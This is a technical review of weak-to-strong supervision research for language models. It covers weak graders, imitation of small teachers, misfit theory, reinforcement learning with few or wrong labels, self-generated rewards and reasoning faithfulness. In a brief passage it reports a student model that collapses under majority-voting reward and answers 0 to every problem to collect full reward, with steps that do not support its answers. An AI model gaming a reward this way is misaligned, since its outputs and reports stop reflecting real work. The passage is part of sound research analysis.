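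The method then checks whether the six graders agree about the step, and whether they also tend to agree about the 20 most similar steps in other solutions. A step that passes both checks probably belongs to a kind of reasoning that is easy for the graders to judge.

Chan and colleagues had a model write eight solutions to each question and used the trained step grader to pick the best one. They tested the grader on a cell type that was not in its training data. They report F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed effects and false alarms. A single solution per question scored 53.2, a majority vote among the eight scored 55.6, and the step grader's choices scored 64.0.

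Discarding doubtful labels contributed little to this improvement. A grader trained only on the steps that passed both tests, about 62% of the total, took less computation to train but scored about the same as one trained on all the steps. Another grader, trained on 100,000 of the 351,000 solutions, scored about 64.5. The researchers deliberately included both agreed and disputed steps in that set, so agreement alone was not the best rule for choosing training data.

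The method also depends on trusted data, since all six graders used the true final answer to every training question. The researchers scored only the final answers, so the results don't establish that the steps marked as sound are biologically correct. The six graders were built from one family of models and may share a misconception, in which case steps containing it would pass both tests of agreement.

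### Weak models as a source of hints

A weak model can sometimes help correct a stronger model's solution to a problem that the weak model can't solve itself. In *Woodpecker Distillation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut off solutions by Qwen3-4B partway through, had a weaker model, Gemma-3-4B, insert a short hint, and let Qwen continue. Given 16 attempts at each problem it had initially failed, Qwen solved 26.2% of them at least once with hints and 24.2% without. The larger gain on the 2025 AIME, from 57.1% to 61.9%, amounts to one extra problem out of 21.

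The training method compares several hints at the same point in a solution. A program checks which hints lead to the right final answer. A frozen copy of the student shows how the successful and unsuccessful hints change the probability of each next token. The student learns to favour the tokens that the successful hints made more likely, without seeing the hints. The method finds points where a failing solution can still reach the right answer, which may not be where the first mistake occurred.

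Training raised average accuracy on 1,763 problems from 53.4% to 54.8%, while imitating the student's own correct solutions raised it to 53.8%. The 1.4-point gain is about 25 problems and is smaller than the margin of error for a single score on this many problems, which is more than two points. Results were similar with another random seed and another weak model, which makes the gain somewhat more convincing. There was no gain when the student supplied its own hints.

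Every training problem needs a correct answer that a program can check, and this checking took 86% of the running time. A developer who has those answers could use ordinary reward training instead. Wang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include that option, so their experiment is weak evidence for using hints from a less capable model.

### Matching the method to the trusted answers

A developer who has only a calibration set should start by giving the annotator help, because the set is enough to test whether the help works. The annotator can label half of the tasks unaided and half with an assistant or a debate, and the developer can compare J for the two halves. If the annotator's confidence rises but J doesn't, the help isn't worth providing. If a specialist is available for a few days, the best use of that time is probably to write reference answers to problems that the student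 will attempt many times.

Trust filters make sense when the supervisor is an open model and the developer already has correct answers to many similar tasks in the same format. Without these, the filter may be no better than chance, as in the transfer from science questions to mathematics. A developer should also train one student on the filtered labels and another on a random sample of the same size. If the two score about the same when graded against trusted answers, the filter has discarded labels without improving the student.

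## Training a student to imitate a weak teacher's solutions

The simplest way to use the finished labels is to train the student to imitate them. Some students trained this way have ended up far better than their teachers, and others have ended up worse than they were before training.

### Labels from a GPT-2-level model

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older. For the language tasks, they turned 22 datasets into questions with two possible answers. For the chess task, the student had to find the best first move in a puzzle. For the reward modelling task, it had to predict which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which developers use to train chatbots.

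| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 0.2 with very weak teachers, often over 0.5 with the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 0.4 when teacher and student are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | No clear benefit |

Weak labels worked least well for reward modelling. This is a problem for developers because reward modelling, which involves comparing two replies, is the task most like an annotator's grading.

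Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks by adding a second term to the training loss. In plain fine-tuning, the loss rises whenever the student departs from the weak label. The added term, called the confidence loss, rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction even when the weak label contradicts it. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, probably because their own predictions were less reliable.

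Training in several small steps helped on chess. The smallest model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which labelled data for the next, and so on up to the largest student. The same chain gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. No method worked on all three kinds of task.

The confidence loss also needs a fixed list of possible answers. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* that it doesn't extend naturally to tasks where the student writes free text, such as a worked solution. For those tasks, researchers have mostly changed which solutions the student imitates.

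### Long solutions from a small teacher

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, took small models that an earlier project had trained with GRPO to reason at length, and used them as teachers for larger models without that training. All the models came from the Qwen2.5 family. Each teacher wrote one solution to every training problem, drawn from levels 3–5 of MATH. The students then imitated all of these solutions, only those with correct answers, or only those with wrong answers. Their average scores on four mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond were:

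| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before training | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 14B | 7B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 32B | 14B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter student was initially about as good as its teacher, yet copying all of the teacher's solutions raised the student's average by 15 points. The two larger students had teachers that were smaller than they were but scored about 15 points higher because of their reward training. The results for these two students are therefore weak evidence about learning from a supervisor who is worse at the task.

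An even weaker teacher, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved only 32.2% of the problems in MATH-500. Copying all of its solutions lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score on that test from 60.2% to 52.0%, while copying only the correct ones raised it to 69.2%. Yuan and colleagues measure success with a formula similar to the PGR, using a reward-trained student as the standard of comparison. Like the PGR, their formula ignores the student's starting score, so the student that got worse still counts as recovering 41% of the gap.

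The most surprising result is that training on solutions with wrong answers raised the averages by 13 to 17 points. For the 7-billion-parameter student, Yuan and colleagues' table shows an average of 43.8 with these solutions and 45.6 with the full set, although they write that the wrong-answer solutions worked better.

One example shows how a wrong solution can help. The problem is to find the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten subsets of {1, 2, …, 10} in which each subset contains the one before it. In a sequence of n subsets, each of the ten numbers can first appear in any of the n subsets or in none, so there are (n + 1)^10 sequences of that length. The total is 2^10 + 3^10 + … + 11^10. The teacher found this sum but took the last digit of 5^10 to be 0 instead of 5, so it answered 0 when the correct answer is 5. The untrained student wrote a short Python program to calculate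 3^10 and answered 9. After training on the teacher's solutions, it used the teacher's method and got the arithmetic right.

A wrong solution may also teach the student how to format an answer. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 14.1% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing, very likely because many of its responses contained no answer the grading program could read. After imitating only wrong solutions to mathematics problems, it scored 35.9%. Some of the gain probably came from better formatting, as in the experiments that trained a student on a single problem, but Yuan and colleagues did not measure how much.

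The three training sets differed in more than correctness. The wrong solutions come from problems the teacher failed, which are harder on average, and a good teacher produces few of them. The experiment therefore supports keeping wrong solutions when they contain a sound method, as He and colleagues found with low step error rates. It doesn't show that correctness is unimportant, and removing the wrong solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average by five points.

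Training the 7-billion-parameter student on the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's correct solutions also took one twenty-fifth as long as training it with GRPO. The student scored 79.0% on MATH-500 after imitation and 80.2% after GRPO, while its average over the five tests was about 3% higher with imitation. But the teacher had already gone through GRPO training with correct answers, and filtering its solutions required correct answers again, so the method saves computing time only for a developer who has trusted answers.

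### More solutions from a cheaper model

With a fixed amount of computation, the developer must also choose between a few solutions per problem from a better model and many from a worse one. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared these options using equal computation. The computation per solution is roughly proportional to the model's size, so Gemma2-9B can write three solutions for every one by Gemma2-27B. If the smaller model solves a problem 30% of the time and the larger one 45%, three attempts by the smaller model include a correct solution with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 66%.

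They sampled one or ten solutions per MATH problem from the larger model and three or thirty from the smaller, then discarded all solutions with wrong final answers. Three measures describe what remained:

- Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct solution. It was 11% higher for the smaller model at the low budget and 6% higher at the high budget.
- Diversity is the average number of different correct solutions per problem. It was 86% and 125% higher.
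- The false positive rate here means the share of the remaining solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which differs from the grader's false positive rate used elsewhere. It was 7% higher.

The last figure is rough because the researchers read only 50 solutions from each model, and the difference is at most about four solutions.

Students of three sizes learned more from the smaller model's solutions. Even Gemma2-27B did better after imitating Gemma2-9B than after imitating itself, by 5.8% at the low budget and 4.3% at the high one, in relative terms. The extra bad reasoning in the smaller model's solutions did no visible harm, as another model judged that students of both teachers had similar shares of right answers with wrong reasoning. Keeping just one correct solution per problem gave worse results than keeping them all, so it is worth training on several different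 solutions.

The advantage was larger with commercial models. In August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $10.50 per million output tokens and Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.30, so one solution from Pro cost as much as 35 from Flash. At equal cost, students trained on Flash's solutions scored 11% to 32% higher than students trained on Pro's. They still scored 6% to 19% higher with five Flash solutions per problem, at about a seventh of the cost.

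All of these comparisons filtered solutions using known correct answers. When Bansal and colleagues removed the filter, more than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models had wrong answers, and the larger model's solutions became slightly better to learn from than the smaller model's. Filtering with a language model instead cut the share of wrong answers to about 25%, but the larger model's solutions were still slightly better. Even without known correct answers, students learned more from Flash's solutions than from Pro's. However, two of the three students learned more from five unfiltered Flash solutions per problem than from 35, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the larger number of bad solutions among the 35.

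A developer who has the final answers to a set of problems should sample many solutions from a cheap model and keep the ones that reach those answers, but without the answers it should prefer fewer solutions from a better model. Neither option is available with a human annotator, who can't write thirty solutions to the same problem.

### Filtering by agreement with the student

A developer without trusted answers can check the teacher's answers against the student's own. Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-70b, a 70-billion-parameter model, using three much smaller models as teachers. They divided the training problems in half. Each teacher learned from the reference solutions to one half and then wrote solutions to the other half. The student received the questions from that second half without the reference solutions.

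Imitating all of the teacher's solutions worked poorly on mathematics, so the researchers added a first stage that selects among them. Before any training, the student attempts each problem with a few example solutions in its prompt. If its final answer matches the teacher's, both solutions go into the training set; otherwise, both are discarded. Since the student and the teacher often reason differently, a match suggests that the answer is right. With the weakest teacher, Gemma-2b, a student trained this way scored 27 points higher on GSM8K than one trained on all of the teacher's solutions.

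In the second stage, the student learns from the teacher's mistakes. In one problem, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has ten. The teacher left out the doubling and answered 15, while the partly trained student reached the correct answer, 25, in two different ways. The student is trained with preference optimization, which makes a preferred solution more likely relative to a rejected solution to the same problem. The preferred solutions are those in which the student is confident. This stage added another 8.5 points on GSM8K.

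Yang and colleagues also report that the student outperformed one trained on the reference solutions on the hardest MATH problems, levels 4 and 5. When Llama3-8b-instruct taught Llama3-70b on OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems, the two stages together beat full imitation by only 3.2 points.

Both stages depend on the student being right more often than the teacher when they disagree. If the student is confidently wrong, the second stage teaches it to reject a correct solution. The first stage fails when both models make the same mistake, which is common among language models. Yang and colleagues warn that repeating the first stage can lower performance when the data is poor. The agreement rule also removes the problems on which the student and teacher differ, which are probably the hard ones.

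### Why a student can beat its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student must improve on its teacher, and by at least a known amount. They call the student's remaining disagreement with the teacher after training the misfit. All three quantities below are average squared differences:

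student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Suppose each key step in a solution earns 2 marks. One solution has one key step and deserves 2 marks, and another has two and deserves 4. The student can already count key steps, so it only has to learn how many marks each is worth. A careless teacher gives both solutions 5 marks, so her mean squared error is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5.

The student can't copy these marks, because it has to award the same amount for every step. The rate closest to the teacher's marks is 3 per step, which gives marks of 3 and 6. The misfit is (2² + 1²)/2 = 2.5. The student's error is (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5, which equals the teacher's error of 5 minus the misfit. This is half the teacher's error, although none of the marks the student trained on were correct.

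The proof treats each possible way of marking as a point, and the squared distance between two points measures how much the marks differ. Training moves the student to the point closest to the teacher among those it can reach. If the correct marks are also within reach, and the reachable points form a shape without dents or holes, then the angle at the student between the teacher and the correct marks is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the correct marks is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

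The result needs four assumptions:

- The label is a number, and the error is the average squared difference.
- The average of any two rules the student can learn is also a rule it can learn. This holds when training changes only the last layer of a network, but not in general when it changes all of them.
- The correct rule is among those the student can learn.
- Training finds the best possible fit to the teacher's labels.

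Charikar and colleagues also prove a version in which the student can only come close to the correct rule and sees a limited number of labels. This adds some error terms to the result. The teacher can make any kind of mistake.

In tests on artificial data and on predictions of molecular properties such as solubility, the gain was close to the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, using a different measure of disagreement. Neither proof covers a student whose parameters are all trained to write whole solutions, so the theorem is at best an analogy for the experiments with worked solutions.

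A developer can measure the misfit without trusted answers, but a large misfit indicates that the student has improved on its teacher only if the student can learn the correct rule. When Charikar and colleagues had a good model teach a poor one instead, the misfit matched the amount by which the student was worse than its teacher.

### When the student copies the errors

Suppose another teacher in the marking example always awards 3.41 marks per key step, giving 3.41 and 6.83. Her error is also 5, because (1.41² + 2.83²)/2 = 5. Unlike the careless teacher's errors, hers follow a rule the student can learn, so the student can match her marks exactly. The misfit is therefore zero, and the student's error is also 5.

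With enough data and training, a large language model could learn to imitate almost any teacher. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited weak labels, plain fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. In practice, the student avoids this because training is short and the rule it already partly knows is easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes. A developer who keeps adding weak labels, or trains on them for longer, may lose the student's advantage over the teacher.

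When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on correct labels often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. On language tasks, stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end. Stopping when the student best matched a held-out set of weak labels captured only about a third of that gain, because those labels contain the same errors as the training labels. A developer should therefore use the calibration set to decide when to stop. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the peak was chosen from noisy scores.

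Another warning sign is a student that agrees with its teacher more often than the teacher is right. Suppose the calibration set shows the teacher is right 70% of the time, and the trained student gives the teacher's answer on 80% of new problems. At least 10% of the student's answers must then repeat the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the teacher's accuracy throughout their plain fine-tuning experiments. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mostly because the student repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

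A worked solution gives a student far more detail to copy than a yes-or-no label does. The 7-billion-parameter student's score on MATH-500 fell to 52.0%, closer to its teacher's 32.2%, which suggests that it learned the teacher's faulty reasoning as well as the layout of its solutions.

### Choosing a teacher

A less accurate weak supervisor can produce a better student than a more accurate one. Yuan and colleagues compared their 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with a 32-billion-parameter model that had no reward training. On a competition test of 40 problems, the large model scored 42.5% and the small one 27.5%. But the 7-billion-parameter student scored 71.2% on MATH-500 after copying the small model's solutions and 67.2% after copying the large model's. That difference is within the margin of error for one test, but the small teacher also produced the better student on the other three tests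 compared. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the explicit reasoning in the small teacher's solutions.

The theorem suggests instead subtracting the misfit from each teacher's error and choosing the teacher with the smallest result. Charikar and colleagues tried this rule with eight teachers on a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fats. It picked the teacher whose student had the lowest error. However, all eight students had larger errors than the subtraction predicted, and the ranking in the middle was only roughly right. The rule also needs some trusted answers to estimate each teacher's error.

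Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn the idea into a general criterion. They divide a teacher's error into a part that the student can reproduce, and so inherits, and a part that it can't. For a simple kind of student, one that always learns the closest rule within its reach:

student's error = error with clean labels + inherited part of the teacher's error

In their example, the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers fit a student whose error would be 2 even with clean labels, and a teacher's error with two parts, of sizes 4 and 1. If the student inherits the small part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it inherits the large part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, so training leaves it worse than its teachers.

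With several teachers, the developer can combine their labels in a weighted average. The weights that make the combined labels most accurate can be very bad for training the student. A teacher with a large error that the student filters out should get a high weight, but a method based only on accuracy will give that teacher almost none.

The developer can't find the inherited part from unlabelled problems, however many there are. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teachers give identical labels and the students learn identical rules, but the correct answers differ. Training on the first teacher's labels raises the error by 1 in one case and lowers it by 3 in the other. Without clean labels, any method of deciding whether to train is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

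A modest number of clean labels is enough to choose the weights, because the number of unknown quantities is at most one less than the number of teachers, no matter how complex the student is. If the labels are yes or no, written as +1 and −1, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most:

(number of teachers − 1) / number of clean labels

With four teachers and 300 clean labels, this is 3/300 = 0.01. The formula assumes the developer has enough unlabelled problems to measure precisely how the trained students' predictions differ.

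Li and Cai tested their theory only on artificial data. In one test, they constructed a group of teachers and ranked them by accuracy and by value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the teachers' errors had no particular pattern and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open whether real teachers differ this much. Their proofs also assume squared error and a student that responds linearly to labels, so that training on the average of two sets of labels gives the average of the students trained on each set. A language model doesn't behave this way when all its parameters are fine-tuned.

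The criterion still suggests a practical test that doesn't depend on those assumptions. The developer can have each candidate teacher solve the same few hundred problems, train a separate copy of the student on each set of solutions, and compare the copies on test problems with trusted answers. With 300 test problems, a difference of less than about eight percentage points between two copies could easily be due to chance. If no teacher is clearly better, the developer can choose the cheapest. The developer should also test the untrained student, and if it scores as well as the trained copies, the developer shouldn't train on any of these solutions.

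## Checking and preparing the student before reward training

How well reward training works depends heavily on what the student can already do. Rahman and colleagues gave the same weak supervision to students with different pretraining. Some improved after training on eight problems, or on answers that were mostly wrong, while others gained little. Before training, a developer can check how a student is likely to respond and prepare a student that would otherwise fail.

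### The students and the supervision

The students were open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama family. The Qwen2.5 students were general models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion. The mathematics models had been pretrained on another trillion tokens of mathematical text. The Llama students were instruction-tuned models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The training problems were competition mathematics, university-level science and two kinds of graph puzzle. Pretraining text contains plenty of mathematics, a moderate amount of science and few such puzzles.

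The researchers weakened the supervision in three ways. They gave the student correct answers to as few as eight problems, replaced a chosen share of the answers to 2,048 problems with wrong ones, or withheld the answers entirely and calculated the reward from the student's own outputs. All runs used GRPO with eight sampled answers per problem, and most lasted about 500 steps.

### How soon the training reward levels off

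The training reward is the average reward for the student's answers to its training problems. It rises as the student gets better at those problems, then levels off, or saturates. Rahman and colleagues define the saturation step as the first training step at which the reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. If almost every answer earns a reward by then, nearly all the GRPO advantages are zero and further training changes little.

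With eight training problems, the students had gained this many percentage points when they saturated:

| Training problems | Student | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 25.3 | 14.5 |
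| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 21.0 | – |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 9.1 | – |

The researchers interpret a long climb as a sign that the student is learning methods that carry over to new problems, and early saturation as a sign that it is memorising answers. Llama needed at least 512 problems to improve substantially. Extra data made little difference for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. At step 302, the copy trained on 2,048 mathematics problems scored 1.1 points lower on average than the copy trained on eight.

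But the saturation step is only a rough guide. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated much sooner than the mathematics version but gained slightly more on MATH-500. The Llama student trained on graph puzzles saturated at step 29, yet it gained 10.1 points on one of the two puzzles, where Qwen gained 8.3.

The comparison between families also favours Qwen, because the Qwen students had no instruction tuning. The Llama students were instruction-tuned because untuned Llama models didn't reliably follow the required format. An untuned student can gain many points just by learning the format, as in the experiments that trained Qwen on a single problem. Training on graph puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, though the puzzles can't have taught it much mathematics.

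Some published figures conflict. Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain of 32.1 points appears as 42.6 in a more detailed table. Llama's largest further gain after saturation is negative in several places, although by definition it can't be below zero. The difference between 302 steps and 55 is too large for such errors to explain, but small differences in the table mean little.

### Training on wrong answers

The researchers made each wrong label by sampling 96 of the student's answers to a problem and taking the most common wrong one. These labels are a severe test because the student often gives that answer and is rewarded for it. With up to 30% wrong labels, most students did about as well as with clean ones. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, though other researchers have found wrong labels more harmful. Llama, and Qwen on graph puzzles, did worse once 50% of the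 labels were wrong.

With 70% of the answers wrong, about 614 of the 2,048 problems still had correct answers, far more than the eight that were enough for Qwen. The wrong answers also followed no common rule, unlike those of an annotator who misapplies the same theorem throughout.

Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same regardless of how many labels were wrong, so a developer who watched only that reward could not tell clean labels from very bad ones.

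### Rewards from the student's own outputs

If there are no reference answers, the developer can generate them from the student's own answers. In the majority-voting runs, the student answered each problem 16 times, and its most common answer became the reference. Another method, self-certainty, rewards the student for being confident. It measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, averaged over the response.

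Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried. Majority voting helped only the mathematics-trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On science, Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while but collapsed after about 500 steps. Late in that run, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose and derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, but gave 0 as its final answer to both problems. All its answers to each problem agreed, so they all earned the full reward.

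He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain this collapse with a simple model of voting. If training fully adapted the student to one vote, the odds of the majority answer would change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the student. If each round of voting doubles an answer's odds, an answer that starts with a probability of 40% rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% over four rounds, whether it is right or wrong. Real training moves the probability in the same direction, but only part of the way each round. Voting can therefore make a student more reliable on problems it usually gets right, but it gives the student no information that would correct a common mistake.

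They also trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 problems, using a reward for confidence. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. When they trained the same model on about 17,000 problems with majority voting, it initially kept up with a copy trained on correct answers, but its accuracy then fell while the voting reward kept rising. Careful tuning delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps but didn't prevent it.

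Runs with 32 or 128 training problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The student even improved on competition tests after training on 32 problems for which nearly all its majority answers were wrong. Here too, the training must have drawn out abilities the student already had.

*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) reports that every self-generated reward it tested eventually led to the same collapse. Llama-3.1-8B got worse from the start. For the other students, the published scores come from the point in training with the highest validation accuracy, which a developer can't find without trusted answers.

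### Labels chosen for consistency

A model can also label a fixed set of examples before training starts, so that the labels don't shift as the student changes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for a set of labels in which a pretrained model could predict each label from the others. To score a set, they hid one label at a time, showed the model the rest, and measured how much probability it gave to the hidden one. They also enforced simple rules, for example that two different answers to a problem can't both be right.

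The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that improves the score and occasionally accepts one that doesn't. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own labels and compared the results with training on other labels:

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
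| Judging solutions to grade-school mathematics | Correct | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | Correct | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | Crowd workers | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The model's own labels were better than those of the crowd workers, who gave one judgment per pair of replies. On the blog posts, five people were right only 60% of the time. For tasks like these, a developer should check whether an annotator's labels are better than those the student can produce for free.

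The method can't find a preference that the model has no reason to expect. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. They also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with the company's human labels, but it scored lower on mathematics and code. The mathematics task in the table involves only grade-school problems, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could label olympiad solutions this way.

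The rules were essential for choosing between replies. Without them, the search nearly always gave every pair the same label, much as the voting student answered 0 to everything. Labels with random errors gave worse results than the model's own labels, even at the same accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the model's own labels better fitting its understanding of the task.

These methods use no labels for the task, but they depend on pretraining, so *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the whole process as semi-supervised.

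### Whether the steps support the answer

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that would explain why some students fail. They first measured how varied the students' solutions were, using GPT-4o to compare pairs of solutions and group those that used the same strategy. Llama's solutions to the eight mathematics problems were more varied than Qwen's. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the common idea that a failing student has too few ways of solving a problem.

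That result depends on an unusual measure of variety:

diversity = (effective number of strategies − 1) / (actual number of strategies − 1)

The effective number of strategies is lower than the actual number when the student uses some strategies much more than others. If a student writes 16 solutions and uses two strategies eight times each, both numbers are 2 and its diversity is 1. If it uses one strategy 12 times and four others once each, the actual number is 5, but the effective number is about 2.5 and its diversity is 0.37. The formula measures how evenly a student uses its strategies, so Llama's higher score doesn't show that it had more of them.

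The researchers then measured reasoning faithfulness, the extent to which the written steps support the final answer. A response with a wrong answer can still be faithful if its steps lead to that answer. The response to the sucrose problem was unfaithful because its steps led to 68.4 g but it gave 0 as the final answer. OpenAI's o3 model scored each response 1 if the steps supported the answer, 0.5 if they supported it with large gaps, and 0 if they didn't support it. At selected points in training, o3 graded 16 responses to each of eight training problems.

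Faithfulness by itself distinguished the students on only one of the three tasks, mathematics, where Llama's correct answers were faithful much less often than Qwen's. This suggests that Llama had memorised many of its correct answers. On science, all the students had high shares of faithful responses, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama had similar shares.

A combined measure, diversity among only the faithful responses, was highest for the most successful student on each task. With three students in mathematics, three in science and two on graph puzzles, this would happen by chance about one time in 18. The researchers also adopted this measure only after seeing that neither diversity nor faithfulness worked alone.

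The grading is also somewhat uncertain. Two other models agreed fairly well with o3 (Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65), but this check used only a small sample of responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and none from Llama, whose low score is the main finding. Low faithfulness is a reason to inspect a student more closely, but it hasn't been shown to predict how a new student will do.

### Preparing a student that would fail

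If a student lacks the necessary background, the developer can try to supply it before reward training. Rahman and colleagues tested this on the untuned version of Llama-3.2-3B. They pretrained one copy further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then trained each copy to imitate solutions to the same 43,500 mathematics problems. The solutions either included a long reasoning trace, in which the writer explores the problem and checks its work, or consisted only of the tidy write-up that follows the trace.

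| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own instruction tuning | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Tidy solutions | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | No gain | Modest gain |
| Further pretraining and tidy solutions | No gain | Modest gain | No gain |
| Further pretraining and reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

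Reasoning traces helped in two of the three settings without further pretraining, and in all three with it. They also made the student's responses more faithful, as the researchers had expected. But the student learned a whole way of working from the traces, so the experiment can't show that greater faithfulness caused the improvement.

The instruction-tuned model gained nothing from eight problems here, although it gained 10.8 points in the main experiment. The later runs allowed responses four times as long, which may partly explain the difference.

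The researchers describe the tidy solutions as final answers without reasoning, but their published example is a five-step calculation of a limit, which looks much like a solution an annotator would write. If annotators' worked solutions have the same effect, they wouldn't prepare a student like this one for reward training, even if they were all correct.

The traces came from OpenThoughts-114K, a public dataset that Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) describe in *OpenThoughts*. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoner than the Llama student, generated them. The dataset's makers then discarded traces with wrong answers, checking the mathematics against known answers. The remedy therefore relies on a strong teacher and trusted answers, both of which a developer with a weak supervisor is assumed to lack.

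This considerably limits the claim for weak supervision. After the preparation, the student could learn from a few labels or from bad ones, but strong supervision had already taught it how to reason. Rahman and colleagues similarly call reward training the last stage of a process whose success is largely determined beforehand. The need for strong supervision is a small obstacle in mathematics, where anyone can download the traces, but nobody could write them in a field where no model or affordable expert reasons well.

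Some of these requirements may be less strict than they seem. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers in later versions of their dataset, and none improved the student significantly. They also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on the target tests, but QwQ-32B is still a strong reasoner. The small teachers in Yuan and colleagues' imitation experiments are closer to weak supervisors, though they too had gone through reward training with correct answers. Nobody in these studies prepared a failing student with traces from a supervisor that usually gets the task wrong.

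### Why pretraining matters

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why a student needs suitable pretraining to surpass its supervisor. The paper represents each possible labelling rule as a direction in a very high-dimensional space. One direction is the correct rule, and the supervisor's direction differs somewhat from it. Pretraining sets the student's starting direction.

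Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, which in such a space is almost at right angles to the correct one. For the kind of difficult rule they study, the student then makes no real progress, even with correct labels. If pretraining has brought it close enough to the correct rule, training on weak labels pulls it closer still. The proof limits its remaining error, measured as the squared distance from the correct direction:

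error ≤ k × starting limit + (1 − k) × final limit

As k falls from 1 during training, the limit moves from its starting value towards a lower final value, which grows with the square of the bias in the weak labels. The student therefore improves at first, then plateaus at a level set by the supervisor's errors. In simulations, very long training also moved the student back towards the supervisor's level.

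For three example rules, the proof requires the student to start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction. In simulations, it could start up to about 50 degrees away. The theory therefore explains why a good start matters, but a developer can't use it to determine how good that start must be.

Yao and colleagues also tested real language models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same family supervised them by labelling which of two replies was more helpful or harmless. Pythia surpassed its supervisor only after roughly the first 15 versions, and its accuracy then levelled off.

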